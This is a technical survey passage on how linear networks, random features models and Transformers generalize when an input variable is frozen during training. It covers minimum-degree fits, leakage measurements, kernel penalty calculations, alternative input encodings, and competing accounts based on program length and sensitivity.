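A larger constant requires a smaller initialization. With x₁ frozen at 1, the target 2 + 3x₁ + x₂ has a constant of 5, and an initialization of 0.1 leaves x₁ with a coefficient of 2.28, nearly half of the total. Reducing that coefficient to 0.02 requires an initialization of about 0.001. The intercept still moves first, but it must move further to fit a larger constant, and the product uv grows exponentially in the meantime.

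Abbe and colleagues proved the general result for diagonal networks of depth two or more. For every tolerance ε, there is a range such that if all parameters start at random values within it, the training error goes to zero and the weight on the frozen variable stays below ε. The proof fixes a time by which the remaining error in the constant is at most ε/8, and chooses the range so that the product of the frozen variable's weights is still below ε/8 at that time. After that, the error keeps its sign, so the intercept and the product can only move in the same direction. Because so little error remains, the product cannot grow beyond 3ε/8.

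The permitted range of starting values increases with depth. For a constant of 1 and ε = 0.1, the formulas in the proof require starting values below about 0.000004 for two layers and below about 0.07 for three. The first figure is very conservative, since a start of 0.1 left only 0.065 in the calculation above. Depth helps because the gradient of each weight contains the product of all the other weights in its chain, and a product of more small numbers is smaller. The other variables' weights also grow slowly at first for this reason.

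### Fully connected linear networks

In a fully connected network, every unit in a layer receives all the outputs of the layer before. With two layers, the output is

w₂·(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where W₁ is a table of weights, w₂ and b₁ are lists of numbers, and b₂ is a single number. (Machine learning researchers usually call b₁ and b₂ biases.) If xₖ is frozen at 1, the first-layer weights attached to it enter the output in exactly the same way as b₁. They have the same gradient and undergo the same changes, so their initial difference from b₁ persists. This is the behaviour of the single layer again. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) has the general statement: components of the first layer that are perpendicular to all training inputs never change, however deep the network is.

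The new element, the last intercept b₂, adds directly to the output, whereas changes in b₁ are first multiplied by w₂. If all parameters start at a small scale, b₂ changes at a rate that does not depend on that scale, and the other parameters change slowly. b₂ therefore fits most of the constant before the frozen variable's weights have changed much.

*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) also gives evidence that networks learn constants first, in a study with no frozen variables. Early in training, linear networks with intercepts and convolutional image classifiers gave nearly the same output for every input, close to the average label. Rubruck and colleagues proved that linear networks learn this constant component first when the data meet a symmetry condition. They treat a first-layer intercept as the weight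 of an extra input that always equals 1, which is a frozen variable. Their calculation for two layers shows the same asymmetry, with small output weights slowing down the first-layer intercept while the last-layer intercept has an immediate effect.

Even if the constant is learned early, the first layer must grow later to learn the other coefficients, and the frozen variable's weights could grow with it. Abbe and colleagues ruled this out for two layers under a condition on the starting values. In the first phase of their proof, b₂ learns the constant while all other parameters stay small. In the second, W₁ and w₂ grow until they reproduce the coefficients of the variables that do vary. The error in the constant is tiny by then, so b₁ and the frozen variable's weights receive only small updates. In the last phase, the training error falls exponentially, which limits how much any parameter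 can still change. The weight on the frozen variable goes to zero as the starting scale does.

The condition is that the sum of the squared output weights w₂ initially exceeds the sum of the squared first-layer weights W₁ plus a term for the first-layer intercepts. Gradient descent in very small steps keeps the difference between these sums constant, and the second phase of the proof requires the w₂ sum to stay larger. Common practice violates the condition by a wide margin. PyTorch, a standard library, draws the weights of a layer with n inputs uniformly from between −1/√n and 1/√n. In a two-layer network with 256 hidden units, the squared weights then add up to about ⅓ in w₂ and about 80 in W₁. Scaling down all the weights doesn't help, because both sums shrink by the same factor. The theorem also excludes targets that are constant on the training data.

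Experiments suggest that the result holds more widely. In their 2022 paper, Abbe and colleagues trained linear networks with layers of 256 units on the target

1 + 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4x₃ − … + 12x₁₁,

freezing one variable at a time. As they added layers or reduced the starting scale of a three-layer network, the error moved from the value for an equally divided constant to the value for dropping the frozen variable. For this target the change was for the worse. With x₁₁ frozen, dividing the constant equally gives a squared error of 121 on unseen inputs, and dropping x₁₁ gives 576.

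Depth and starting scale both affect the results of these experiments. A network with L layers has L sets of intercepts that can contribute to the constant, so one would expect the first set's share to fall as L grows, even if the starting scale stays the same. The proofs cover only the effect of a vanishing scale. To isolate that effect, Abbe and colleagues later trained a four-layer network on all 8,192 inputs of 13 binary variables and measured how much each layer's intercepts contributed to the learned constant. At small scales, the last layer's intercept supplied nearly all of the constant, and the contributions of the other three layers went to zero.

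Abbe and colleagues conjecture that this happens in fully connected linear networks of depth two or more, without the condition on the starting values. The first phase of their proof carries over to deeper networks, and the last phase does too if the network reaches that phase's starting point. The middle phase is difficult to extend because the weights of a deeper network may grow in several stages, each needing its own bound on the first-layer intercepts. The conjecture still appears to be open for three or more layers.

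## When a learner keeps a frozen variable: inputs with more than two values

With binary inputs, a random features model leaves about 1/(d + 1) of a constant on a frozen variable, where d is the number of variables, so this share vanishes as d grows. If the other variables can take three or more values, the share can stay large. Pushkin and colleagues proved this for the smallest case, in which the target is 1 and x₁ is frozen at 1. With the activation (1 + z)² and the usual random weights, the learned function tends to

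3/5 + (2/5)x₁

as first the number of features and then d go to infinity. At x₁ = −1 this gives 0.2 instead of 1. The constant 1 is the only fit of degree 0, so the model does not reach the lowest degree even approximately. The distribution of the training inputs makes no difference to the limit, provided that training covers a grid with at least three values for every variable except x₁.

### Three ways to build a constant

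The proof inverts a large matrix, but a short calculation gives the same numbers. As before, the calculation uses the smallest sum of squared output weights that can produce a given function. Training from zero reaches the fit for which this sum is smallest.

The *kernel* of a random features model is the average, over the random weights, of a feature's value at one input x times its value at another input x′. If the kernel is a sum of terms of the form h(x)h(x′), a model with many features can produce c·h(x) at a cost of c². For the activation (1 + z)², the kernel depends on two quantities. One is the variance of z = w·x + b over the random weights, which is s = (1 + |x|²)/d, where |x|² is the sum of the squared variables. The other is the covariance between z at x and z at x′, which is c = (1 + x·x′)/d. Since z is normally distributed, the kernel works out as

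(1 + s)(1 + s′) + 4c + 2c²,

where s′ is the variance at x′. Each part supplies some functions at a certain cost.

| Part of the kernel | Functions it supplies | Cost at coefficient 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + s)(1 + s′) | 1 + s | 1 |
| 4c | the constant 1, and each variable xᵢ | d/4 |
| 2c² | each square xᵢ² | d²/2 |

The last part also gives products of two variables, which don't matter here, and more heavily penalized versions of the constant and the single variables.

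The output has to be 1 on the training data, and the model can contribute to it in three ways. It can use the constant function with coefficient p, which adds a penalty of dp²/4. Because x₁ is always 1 in training, it can also use x₁ with coefficient q, which adds a penalty of dq²/4. Or it can use 1 + s with coefficient r. That function adds almost no penalty itself, but it contains every xᵢ² with coefficient 1/d, and these squares vary in training, so the model has to cancel them. Cancelling one adds a penalty of (d²/2)(r/d)² = r²/2, so cancelling all d of them adds dr²/2. This leaves the constant r, up to a term that vanishes as d grows.

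Training therefore minimises

d(p²/4 + q²/4 + r²/2), with p + q + r = 1.

At the minimum, p = q = 0.4 and r = 0.2. The constant in the learned function is p + r = 0.6, and the weight on x₁ is q = 0.4. Without the third route, the constant and the weight would be equal, as they are in a single linear layer.

The limit is a good approximation at moderate sizes. With 15 variables and unlimited features, the exact minimum has a weight of 0.39 on x₁. Pushkin and colleagues trained a model with 1,024 features on 65,536 inputs drawn from the standard bell curve, with x₁ set to 1, and measured a weight of 0.374 ± 0.017. The model also ended close to the predicted function when they used inputs with the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 instead.

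### Why the third value matters

For variables that are always +1 or −1, every square equals 1 and s is the same for all inputs. The function 1 + s is then the constant 2 + 1/d, so there is no variation to cancel. Producing the constant 1 this way takes r close to ½ and adds about ¼ to the quantity being minimized, while producing it with x₁ still adds d/4. The split between the two that minimizes the total leaves 1/(d + 1) on x₁, as in the binary calculation.

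Two values are usually enough for this even if they are not opposites. Suppose each of the other variables is either 1 or 2. On these values x² = 3x − 2, so the model can cancel the squares with single variables, which carry a much smaller penalty than squares. Each cancellation adds a penalty of (d/4)(3r/d)², and the total is about 9r²/4, however many variables there are. With three values this no longer works, because no linear formula agrees with x² at three points. Only squares can cancel squares in that case, and the total penalty grows in proportion to d.

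The variation that the model must remove to fit the data exactly is small. With Gaussian inputs and d = 15, the function ½(1 + s) has an average squared error of about 0.03 on the training data, and the error shrinks as d grows. A learner that tolerated this error could produce nearly all of the constant without x₁, so the weight of 2/5 depends on fitting the data exactly.

### Small random weights

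The usual random weights have variance 1/d, so they shrink as variables are added. Pushkin and colleagues also studied a *small-feature regime*, in which d stays fixed while ε, the variance of the random weights and intercepts, goes to zero. They proved that the model does reach the lowest degree in this regime.

The theorem covers polynomial activations with a nonzero coefficient on every power up to the highest, such as (1 + z)², and polynomial targets that the model can express. Let m be the lowest degree of any polynomial that fits the data. As the number of features goes to infinity and then ε goes to zero, the minimum-norm solution comes arbitrarily close to the set of polynomials of degree at most m, with high probability. The target may depend on all the variables, and the seen region can have any shape. The random weights need not be normal, as long as all their moments are finite.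 If the activation's degree is too low to express the target, the model learns the best polynomial approximation on the training data, and the theorem applies to that approximation.

The proof compares penalties as in the binary case, but with 1/ε in place of d, so a term of degree k has a penalty of about 1/εᵏ. Some fit of degree m exists, and its penalty is at most a constant times 1/εᵐ. If the squared coefficients of the fit with the smallest penalty add up to e at a higher degree k, its penalty is at least a constant times e/εᵏ. That penalty can't exceed the penalty of the degree-m fit, so e is at most a constant times εᵏ⁻ᵐ, which goes to zero as ε does.

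The difficult step is the lower bound. On binary inputs the penalties for different terms add up, but on real inputs the terms can interact. Flipping the sign of one random weight shows that odd and even powers of a variable do not interact. However, the constant and x₁² are both even, and they can interact because their coefficients tend to be positive in the same features. Pushkin and colleagues had to show that such interactions cannot give a high-degree term a small penalty.

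The variance of the weights goes to zero in both regimes, but the results differ because d is fixed in only one of them. If the weights have variance ε, the penalty per unit of r² is 1 + d/2 for the route through 1 + s and about 1/(4ε) for x₁. With d fixed, shrinking ε keeps raising the penalty for x₁ and leaves the other unchanged. But if ε = 1/d, both penalties grow in proportion to d, so their ratio settles at a fixed value and x₁ never drops out.

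For targets that depend on only a few variables, there is a general version of this argument. Suppose the relevant and irrelevant variables are independent in training. For each setting of the relevant variables, one can average the model's output over the irrelevant ones. The squared error then splits into two parts:

(error of the averaged output)² + (variance of the output as the irrelevant variables change).

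The averaged output comes from a random features model with only a few variables, a smoother activation and small weights. By the theorem, minimising its error alone and taking the minimum-norm solution would give a fit of the lowest degree. The variance adds a penalty on the output weights, which can change which fit is optimal. For the constant target, this penalty makes the model cancel the squares.

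The same penalty applies to binary inputs but does little harm there. In a feature such as (1 + z)², the coefficients of single variables and of products have random signs, so they average out when all the output weights are equal. The coefficient of xᵢ² is wᵢ², which is never negative, so the squares add up. On binary inputs, however, the squares are constant and contribute no variance.

### Other activations

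The activation strongly affects how much of the constant ends up on x₁. Pushkin and colleagues compared five activations on the constant target, with 15 variables, 1,024 features and bell-curve inputs. The table gives the learned weight on x₁ for each. The smooth activations are the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and softplus, a rounded version of ReLU.

| Activation | Usual weights (variance 1/15) | Small weights (variance 0.0009) |
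|---|---|---|
| (1 + z)² | 0.374 | 0.001 |
| ReLU | 0.431 | 0.430 |
| ReLU − 1 | 0.217 | −0.001 |
| Softplus | 0.208 | −0.001 |
| Sigmoid | 0.007 | −0.001 |

The sigmoid almost eliminates x₁ even with the usual weights because of symmetry. Its values at z and −z add up to 1, and for any input the random z is as likely to be positive as negative, so the average feature is exactly ½ for every input. Equal output weights then produce a constant with no squares to cancel, and this constant does not become harder to represent as d grows. For the other activations in the table, the average feature changes with |x|², as 1 + s does.

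ReLU is the only activation whose result did not change when the random weights shrank. Multiplying z by a positive number multiplies ReLU(z) by the same number, so smaller random weights only rescale all the features. Larger output weights compensate for this, and the simplest fit stays the same. Pushkin and colleagues attribute the failure to ReLU being 0 at z = 0, which violates the counterpart of the theorem's condition on the activation. When they subtracted 1 from ReLU's output, every feature gained a constant part that does not shrink with the weights, and the weight on x₁ disappeared. They conjecture that non-polynomial activations need a similar condition, but the theorem does not cover them.

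With the usual weights, Pushkin and colleagues found no polynomial activation that reached the constant fit, and with higher powers the learned function can be more than one degree above it. A model with the activation (1 + z)⁴ and 300,000 features learned a quadratic function of x₁, although the target was again the constant 1. The average of this activation contains |x|⁴ as well as |x|², and removing both raises the penalty on a constant fit to the order of d². A fit with x₁² terms can then have a similar or lower penalty. Pushkin and colleagues conjecture that the gap between the learned degree and the lowest possible degree grows without limit as the degree of the activation increases.

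The models came much closer to the lowest degree on the target x₁x₂ when at least one factor was always equal to 1. In that case, x₁ + x₂ − 1 can replace the product. With 15 variables, 40,000 features and the usual weights, the remaining weight on the product was only 0.042 with ReLU, 0.039 with ReLU − 1, 0.022 with softplus and about zero with the sigmoid.

The penalties for (1 + z)² may explain why the outcomes differ. A constant has a penalty of d/6 when the model combines the two ways of representing it without x₁, and a single variable has a penalty of d/4. Both penalties grow linearly with d, so the model favors the constant over x₁ only weakly at any d. A product of two variables has a penalty of d²/4, while the substitute x₁ + x₂ − 1 has a penalty of d/4 + d/4 + d/6 = 2d/3. The share that stays on the product is 8/(3d + 8), which is 15% for 15 variables and goes to zero as d grows.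 The same model can therefore favor degree 1 over degree 2 while only weakly favoring degree 0 over degree 1.

### A tie that small weights do not resolve

The small-feature theorem guarantees a fit of the lowest degree, but infinitely many fits may have that degree, as for the target x₂² + x₂ + 1 with x₁ frozen at 1. Pushkin and colleagues trained a model on this problem with two variables, 16,384 features, the activation (1 + z)² and weights of variance 0.0025. Its fit had degree 2, as the theorem predicts, but still included x₁.

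The costs show which fit it is heading for. As ε goes to zero, the terms x₁² and x₁x₂ drop out, because they are expensive and cheaper terms can replace them. That leaves the fits

x₂² + x₂ + k + q·x₁, with k + q = 1.

The term x₂² cannot be avoided, and it has the highest cost, but this cost is the same for all of these fits. The largest part of the cost that does depend on k and q is

(q²/4 − k)/ε.

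The minus sign comes from the interaction between the constant and the squares. Features with a large coefficient on x₂² also have a positive constant term, so output weights that produce x₂² tend to produce a large positive constant too. Cancelling it is costly, and a fit that leaves more of it in place is cheaper. Substituting k = 1 − q gives q²/4 + q − 1, which is smallest at q = −2. In the limit, the model therefore learns

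x₂² + x₂ + 3 − 2x₁.

The constant is too high by 2, and the term −2x₁ cancels this error when x₁ = 1. At x₁ = −1, the output is too high by 4. The minimum-profile fit would have been the target, but the profile doesn't account for interactions between terms, which determine the result here.

A model can keep x₁ for two different reasons. With the constant target, only one fit has the lowest degree, and the model with the usual weights does not find it because it does not minimise degree. Smaller weights fix this. With the quadratic target and small weights, the model does minimise degree, but many fits are tied, and the model's penalties select one that uses x₁. Shrinking the weights further does not remove x₁, because the limiting fit also depends on it.

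The *Gaussian kernel*, exp(−|x − x′|²/(2ℓ²)), also favours low degree and can break the same tie correctly. It falls from 1 towards 0 as two inputs move apart, and increasing its length scale ℓ has much the same effect as shrinking the random weights. *Worst-case optimal approximation with increasingly flat Gaussian kernels* (Karvonen and Särkkä, 2019) uses an exact formula for the kernel's penalty. Apart from a damping factor that fades as ℓ grows, the formula penalizes each product of powers separately, and the penalty rises by a factor of ℓ² with every degree. The paper also describes earlier results for other kernels. As the length scale grows, the fits from infinitely smooth kernels tend to polynomials under a condition on the data points, while those from less smooth kernels tend to splines.

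Their main theorem assumes data points that determine a polynomial of a given degree uniquely, which rules out a frozen variable. This case is simple for the Gaussian kernel, however, because the minimum-norm fit is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the training inputs. If all of these inputs have x₁ = 1, every kernel in the sum contains the same factor, exp(−(x₁ − 1)²/(2ℓ²)), and the fit depends on x₁ only through that factor. At x₁ = −1 the factor is 0.14 for ℓ = 1 and 0.98 for ℓ = 10, and it tends to 1 as ℓ grows. In the limit, the fit therefore does not depend on x₁ for any target, including x₂² + x₂ + 1.

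### Changing the encoding

Encoding the same data differently can also remove the dependence on x₁. We can place the n values of a variable at equal distances around a circle instead of numbering them, using the *n-th roots of unity*, the complex numbers whose n-th power is 1. For n = 2 these are +1 and −1, so binary inputs are a special case.

Pushkin and colleagues proved that a random features model with complex weights again fits the data with the lowest possible degree on such inputs. They let the number of features and then d go to infinity, keep the usual scale of the weights, and assume that the activation meets a regularity condition. The proof replaces the sign flip of the binary case with a rotation. Turning the random weight of one variable by one step around the circle doesn't change the distribution of the weights, but it multiplies the coefficient of each power of that variable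 by a different complex number. The coefficients of different powers are therefore uncorrelated, and their penalties add up without interactions. A term of degree k again has a penalty of about dᵏ. Every root of unity also has absolute value 1, so all inputs have the same length, which removes the variation that gave the constant a large penalty for real inputs.

The limit can be slow. For the constant target with x₁ frozen at 1, the activation (1 + z)² and three or more values per variable, the share of the constant that stays on x₁ is

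(8d + 16)/(d² + 16d + 32).

This is 27% for 15 variables and 7% for 100. With 15 variables, the circle improves only modestly on the 39% for real inputs.

Moving to the circle also changes which functions have low degree. The product x₁x₂ now represents addition with wrap-around, because multiplying two points on the circle adds their positions. Ordinary multiplication of the original numbers becomes a different and more complicated polynomial. With five values per variable, any non-constant real-valued function of one variable has degree at least 3, because its coefficients on the powers j and 5 − j always have the same size. Even the original number is no longer a function of degree 1. The theorem guarantees a low degree in the new variables, which may not help if the target was simple in the old ones. Pushkin and colleagues leave open whether the encoding has practical uses.

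A more familiar option is to write each value in binary. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes only binary variables and suggests extending the analysis to larger alphabets this way. A variable x with the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 becomes 2u + v, where u and v are each +1 or −1. Freezing x freezes both u and v. If the target is constant, the binary theorem implies that the learned function's dependence on both vanishes as the number of variables grows.

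But this encoding has its own idea of what is simple. Multiplying out and replacing u² and v² with 1 gives

x² = 5 + 4uv and x³ = 14u + 13v.

In the binary variables, x³ has degree 1, the same as x, and x² has degree 2. A learner that prefers low degree would therefore treat x³ as simpler than x².

Pushkin and colleagues know of no criterion for integers and real numbers in their ordinary form that corresponds to the degree profile for binary inputs. They leave this question open for random features models and for Transformers, whose behaviour on integer inputs varied from task to task.

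## Which fit Transformers learn

The theorems on random features models and linear networks do not cover Transformers, so the evidence about Transformers is mostly experimental. A Transformer turns each input variable into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called *attention* lets every position collect information from other positions, with weights that depend on the input. With binary inputs, Transformers often come very close to the minimum-profile fit, but there are clear exceptions, and no explanation proposed so far accounts for all the results.

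### Binary inputs

Abbe and colleagues ran their main tests on 15 binary variables. The training set contained every seen input, and they averaged results over 10 runs with different random starts. All three tasks appeared in earlier sections.

| Target | Inputs left out | Minimum-profile fit |
|---|---|---|
| Tied triple: x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₂x₀ | those with x₀x₁x₂ = −1 | x₂ − 1.25x₀ + 1.5x₁ |
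| Missing pair: x₁x₂ | those with x₁ = x₂ = −1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| Ring: the sum of all 15 products of three neighbours | those with x₀ = x₁ = x₂ = −1 | the same sum, with x₀x₁x₂ rewritten in lower-degree terms |

The Transformer had 12 layers and *bidirectional* attention, in which every position can use information from every other. In all three tasks, the coefficients of the replaceable products ended close to zero. On the missing pair, the model therefore outputs about −3 when both variables are −1, although every training output lies between −1 and 1. On the ring, the reported error was 8.14 ± 0.9. The minimum-profile fit has an average squared error of 8 over the full input space, because it differs from the target by 1 in each of eight coefficients.

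The ring also tested for a preference for symmetry. Its target stays the same when every variable moves one place round the ring, but its minimum-profile fit changes. A network that favoured symmetric functions would therefore have kept x₀x₁x₂, but the Transformer dropped it. In the majority experiment with 40 variables, it again came close to the less symmetric fit of degree 2, with a small leakage. *Making Transformers Logical* has since adopted all four tasks.

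Abbe and colleagues trained two other kinds of network on the same data. One was a multilayer perceptron, a fully connected network with four hidden layers of ReLU units. The other was a *mean-field* network, which has a single hidden layer and divides its output by the number of units rather than by the square root of that number. With this scaling, the inner weights have to change a lot during training. Both networks favoured the low-degree terms, but they leaked more than the Transformer.

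Whether leakage is harmful depends on the target. If a share α of the product x₁x₂ survives in the missing-pair task, the output on the unseen pair is

−3(1 − α) + α = −3 + 4α.

The target equals 1 there, so the squared error is 16(1 − α)², which shrinks as leakage increases. If the target had been x₁ + x₂ − 1, the training data would have been the same, but the squared error would have been 16α², which grows with leakage. The leakier networks did better on these tasks only because the targets happened to contain the products.

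Another experiment tested whether the perceptron generalizes to longer inputs, where length is the number of entries equal to −1. The target was the product of all 15 variables, and the training set contained every input of length at most r, with r ranging from 6 to 10. Abbe and colleagues prove that for a product of k variables, the only fit of degree at most r has a constant term of C(k − 1, r) up to sign, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things out of n. With k = 15 and r = 10, the constant is 1,001, while the target has no constant term. The average squared error of this fit is therefore more than a million, even though the training set contains 94% of all possible inputs. As r fell, the trained perceptron moved toward the low-degree fit, with a smaller coefficient on the full product and larger low-degree terms.

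### Learning rate and number of variables

The *learning rate* is the size of the steps that training takes. Abbe and colleagues varied it for the perceptron on the missing pair and found that higher rates gave more leakage. The leakage stayed below one half at every rate they could use, but above 0.2 training became too unstable to finish. They chose moderate rates for their main experiments, so the small leakages there reflect those rates as well as the architectures.

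The number of variables also matters for some targets. In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues used the target x₀x₁x₂x₃ and froze x₀ at 1, which made x₁x₂x₃ a lower-degree fit. When the input contained only these four variables, the Transformer almost recovered the target. As they added a few irrelevant variables, the coefficient of x₀x₁x₂x₃ fell rapidly and the network learned x₁x₂x₃ instead. On the missing pair task, however, the Transformer strongly preferred x₁ + x₂ − 1 even with very few variables.

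### Causal attention

Most language models use *causal* attention, in which each position can collect information only from itself and earlier positions. They usually also have *position embeddings*, numbers added to each position's list to mark its place in the sequence. Abbe and colleagues changed their network to causal attention, with and without position embeddings, and trained it on products of two out of 16 variables with one of the two frozen at 1. If x₀ is frozen and the target is x₀x₁, the learned function has the form

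(1 − α)x₁ + αx₀x₁,

and α is the leakage. The table gives the average over 10 runs. Variables are numbered from 0 to 15 in the order in which they enter the network.

| Target | Frozen variable | Leakage without position embeddings | Leakage with position embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀x₁ | x₀ | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| x₀x₁ | x₁ | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| x₁₄x₁₅ | x₁₄ | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| x₁₄x₁₅ | x₁₅ | 0.47 | 0.01 |
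| x₂x₈ | x₂ | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| x₂x₈ | x₈ | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| x₇x₁₃ | x₇ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| x₇x₁₃ | x₁₃ | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With bidirectional attention, the leakage was negligible regardless of the positions of the two variables. With causal attention and no position embeddings, it was large when the first or last variable was frozen. In the first row, the learned function at x₀ = −1 is 0.45x₁ − 0.55x₁ = −0.1x₁, so the network's output on unseen inputs is close to zero. The squared error is 0.81 if the target is x₀x₁ and 1.21 if the target is x₁.

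The first two rows rule out explanations that treat all variables alike. The two tasks differ only in whether x₀ or x₁ is frozen, so swapping the variables' names turns one task into the other. Degree, degree profile, number of variables, average sensitivity and sum of squared coefficients are all unaffected by the swap, so they predict the same leakage in both rows, but the measured values are 0.55 and −0.02. The explanation must involve the order of the variables, and Abbe and colleagues leave it to future work. They also point out that causal attention is an odd choice for inputs with no natural order.

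### Inputs with more than two values

Pushkin and colleagues trained a Transformer on inputs of 15 integer variables, with a fresh batch of 256 random inputs at every step. In their first task, the target was the constant 1, and every variable took the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 except x₁, which was frozen at 1. The Transformer learned the constant and ignored x₁, whereas most of the random features models trained on this target had kept it.

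In the second task, the variables took the values −1, 0 and 1, the target was x₁x₂, and at least one of the two factors was always 1. The fit of lowest degree is again x₁ + x₂ − 1. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the coefficients were noisy for the first half of training, then settled sharply close to

½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²).

This polynomial has degree 4. The measured coefficients were 0.499 for x₁, 0.501 for x₂, 0.500 for x₁x₂, −0.480 for x₁², −0.481 for x₂² and 0.484 for x₁²x₂². The constant and the two remaining coefficients were within about 0.02 of zero.

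On these inputs, the formula equals the smaller of the two numbers. When one factor is 1, the largest possible value, the product equals the other factor, which is also the minimum. The two functions differ on three of the four unseen combinations.

| x₁, x₂ | Target x₁x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Smaller of the two | Value from the measured coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.02 |
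| 0, −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1.00 |
| −1, 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1.00 |
| −1, −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 | −1.00 |

So the Transformer learned a rule that is simple but has a high degree. Another simple rule, copying the output of the nearest seen input, gives the same four values. This result is compatible with the influence of close samples, which Pushkin and colleagues mention as one thing that might drive Transformers.

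Differences in learning rate and stopping point complicate the comparison with binary inputs. Abbe and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 on the binary version of the task. At that rate, the coefficients on the integer version had not settled after six million steps. They were moving toward a function of degree 2 or more, in which x₁x₂ would probably outweigh every other term. The binary runs also stopped once the training error was small, whereas Pushkin and colleagues kept training until the coefficients were stable. They acknowledge that a lower rate or an earlier stop might strengthen the preference for low degree.

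### The shortest program

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed that a Transformer tends to learn the shortest program that fits its training data. To measure length in a language suited to the architecture, they adapted RASP, a programming language whose programs translate into Transformer weights. Each line of their version, RASP-L, needs at most one layer. A program can apply a function to every position separately, or select earlier positions by a yes-or-no test and take the mean, minimum or maximum of their values. It cannot contain loops, and the only arithmetic it can do with positions is to compare them or move by one place.

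To test whether Transformers learn the minimum-profile fit, they used inputs of 20 bits. The target was the AND of all the bits, which is 1 only if every bit is 1. In training, the last five bits were always 1. Half of the examples were all ones, and the others had a single 0 among the first 15 bits. The test inputs were built the same way, but with the 0 among the last five bits. The minimum-profile fit ignores bits that never change in training, so it would output 1 on every test input and be right half the time. The Transformer gave the correct output on every test input.

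A one-line program can compute this target by looking for a 0 anywhere in the input and outputting 1 if there is none. Ignoring the last five bits would require an extra condition on position. According to Zhou and colleagues, the network uses the constant bits because ignoring them takes extra work and does not reduce the training error. They add that the result does not hold for multilayer perceptrons.

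Keeping the constrained variables is correct here because the target depends on them. If the target had been the AND of only the first 15 bits, the training data would have been identical, and the same network would have depended spuriously on five variables.

The experiment is stronger evidence against a preference for the minimum degree profile than against a preference for low degree. The training set contains only 16 different inputs, and the minimum-profile fit on them is the sum of the first 15 bits minus 14. The sum of all 20 bits minus 19 also fits, and it is correct on every test input. Both fits have the minimum degree, 1, and only the comparison of squared coefficients excludes the second. Because no test input has more than one 0, the test also cannot distinguish a network that computes AND from one that adds up the bits.

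Tasks in which the unseen inputs are longer than any in training give wider support for program length. Zhou and colleagues found that Transformers trained to count in sequences of up to 60 numbers were almost perfect at 150, and those trained to copy up to 40 distinct symbols were perfect at 50. Both tasks have short programs in RASP-L. Addition and parity (whether the number of ones is even) do not, and networks trained on them did no better than chance on inputs five or more symbols longer than any in training. Parity does have a short program if the network can write out a running tally, with labels to mark positions. All networks trained this way on lengths of up to 40 were perfect at 50.

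The account is hard to apply because nobody has a feasible way to find the shortest program for a given training set. Zhou and colleagues instead counted a task as easy if they managed to write a short program for it. Choosing a language that matches the architecture partly answers the objection that simplicity depends on the language, since the choice no longer depends on anyone's vocabulary. But they concede that some of RASP-L's restrictions may seem contrived.

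### The reply from surplus variables

Abbe and colleagues answer that the AND result is a boundary case, because all 20 bits matter to the target and so there are no irrelevant variables. Their own Transformer also departed from the minimum-profile fit on x₀x₁x₂x₃ when the input had only four variables. Adding a few more variables restored the preference for low degree.

This is good evidence for the product, but it does not test the AND case with surplus variables. The two networks also differed in their attention. The AND experiment used causal attention, which can produce a leakage of 0.55 with 14 surplus variables. The integer task had 13 surplus variables, and the Transformer still did not learn the lowest-degree fit.

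Surplus variables are not always necessary either. The Transformer still learned the minimum-profile fit on the ring, which has none, but the gap there is small. Abbe and colleagues therefore state the condition in terms of how the total number of variables compares with the degree and the size of the unseen region. In the AND experiment, training covered 16 of about a million inputs, so the unseen region contained almost all of them.

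Zhou and colleagues do not regard the two accounts as contradictory, because neither claims to cover every setting.

### Low sensitivity

A third account starts from *sensitivity*, the number of variables that would each change the output on a given input if flipped alone. The average sensitivity defined earlier is the mean of this number over all inputs. Several studies had found that Transformers tend to learn functions with low average sensitivity. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) instead look at the inputs with sensitivity zero, where flipping any single variable leaves the output unchanged.

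They prove that a Transformer with random parameters has, with probability 1, at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

inputs of sensitivity zero once the number of variables N is large enough. Here D is the length of the list of numbers at each position and L is the number of layers. It follows that functions with fewer such inputs occupy a part of parameter space with zero volume.

Attention averages over N positions, so flipping one variable changes the result by an amount of order 1/N. Only *layer normalisation*, which divides each list of numbers by its spread, can enlarge this change without limit. This requires a spread very close to zero, which occurs only in a small volume of parameter settings. For most settings, then, a flip changes the output too little to turn a clear yes into a clear no. Practical networks add a small constant to the spread before dividing. For these networks, Kövér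 and colleagues prove a stronger result: for long enough inputs, no parameter setting separates yes from no by a fixed margin unless the function is constant.

Transformers favor such functions more than their frequency alone would explain. A random yes-or-no function of many variables has about a 63% chance of having at least one input of sensitivity zero, compared with 100% for a random Transformer on long inputs.

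The theorem helps explain which fit a Transformer learns for some gaps but not others. For the missing pair, it correctly favors x₁ + x₂ − 1 over x₁x₂. The product has sensitivity 2 on every input, whereas the sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1 stays negative when either variable alone is flipped from (−1, −1), giving it sensitivity zero on a quarter of all inputs. When x₀ is frozen and the target is x₀x₁, however, the two obvious fits are x₁ and x₀x₁. Their sensitivities are 1 and 2 respectively on every input, so neither has an input of sensitivity zero, and both occupy zero volume. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer x₁, the fit bidirectional Transformers learn.

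The theorem also concerns very long inputs. For a network with D = 256 and L = 12, the sizes that Abbe and colleagues used, the exponent is about 5.6. With 15 variables, the formula gives about four million inputs, far more than the 32,768 that exist, so the guarantee cannot apply at this length. Kövér and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their experiments, Transformers reliably learned to output the first variable at moderate lengths, even though the theorem rules this function out for long ones. They also learned majority, which has many inputs of sensitivity zero, but failed on parity, which has none.

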